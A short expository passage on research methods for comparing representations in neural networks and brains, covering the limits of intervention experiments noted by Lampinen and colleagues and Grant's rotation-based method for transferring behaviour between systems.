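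Interventions also don't show that the researcher has found everything that matters. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually decide what to change using methods that favour the strongest features, so they may never test the weaker ones. A large change to one feature can also hide the effect of another. Grant's method partly avoids the problem of missing weaker features because it looks for activity that affects behaviour, even if that activity accounts for little of the variance. But it can find only what matters for the behaviour being tested, which is why Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible.

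Neuroscientists can often record brain activity but not replace it. Grant developed a version of the method for this situation, which needs only recordings from one of the two systems to learn the rotations. In a test with two artificial networks, one standing in for the brain, it transferred behaviour into that network better than stitching did. Grant could check this because both systems were artificial. With a real brain, researchers would still have to stimulate the neurons to find out whether the behaviour transfers.
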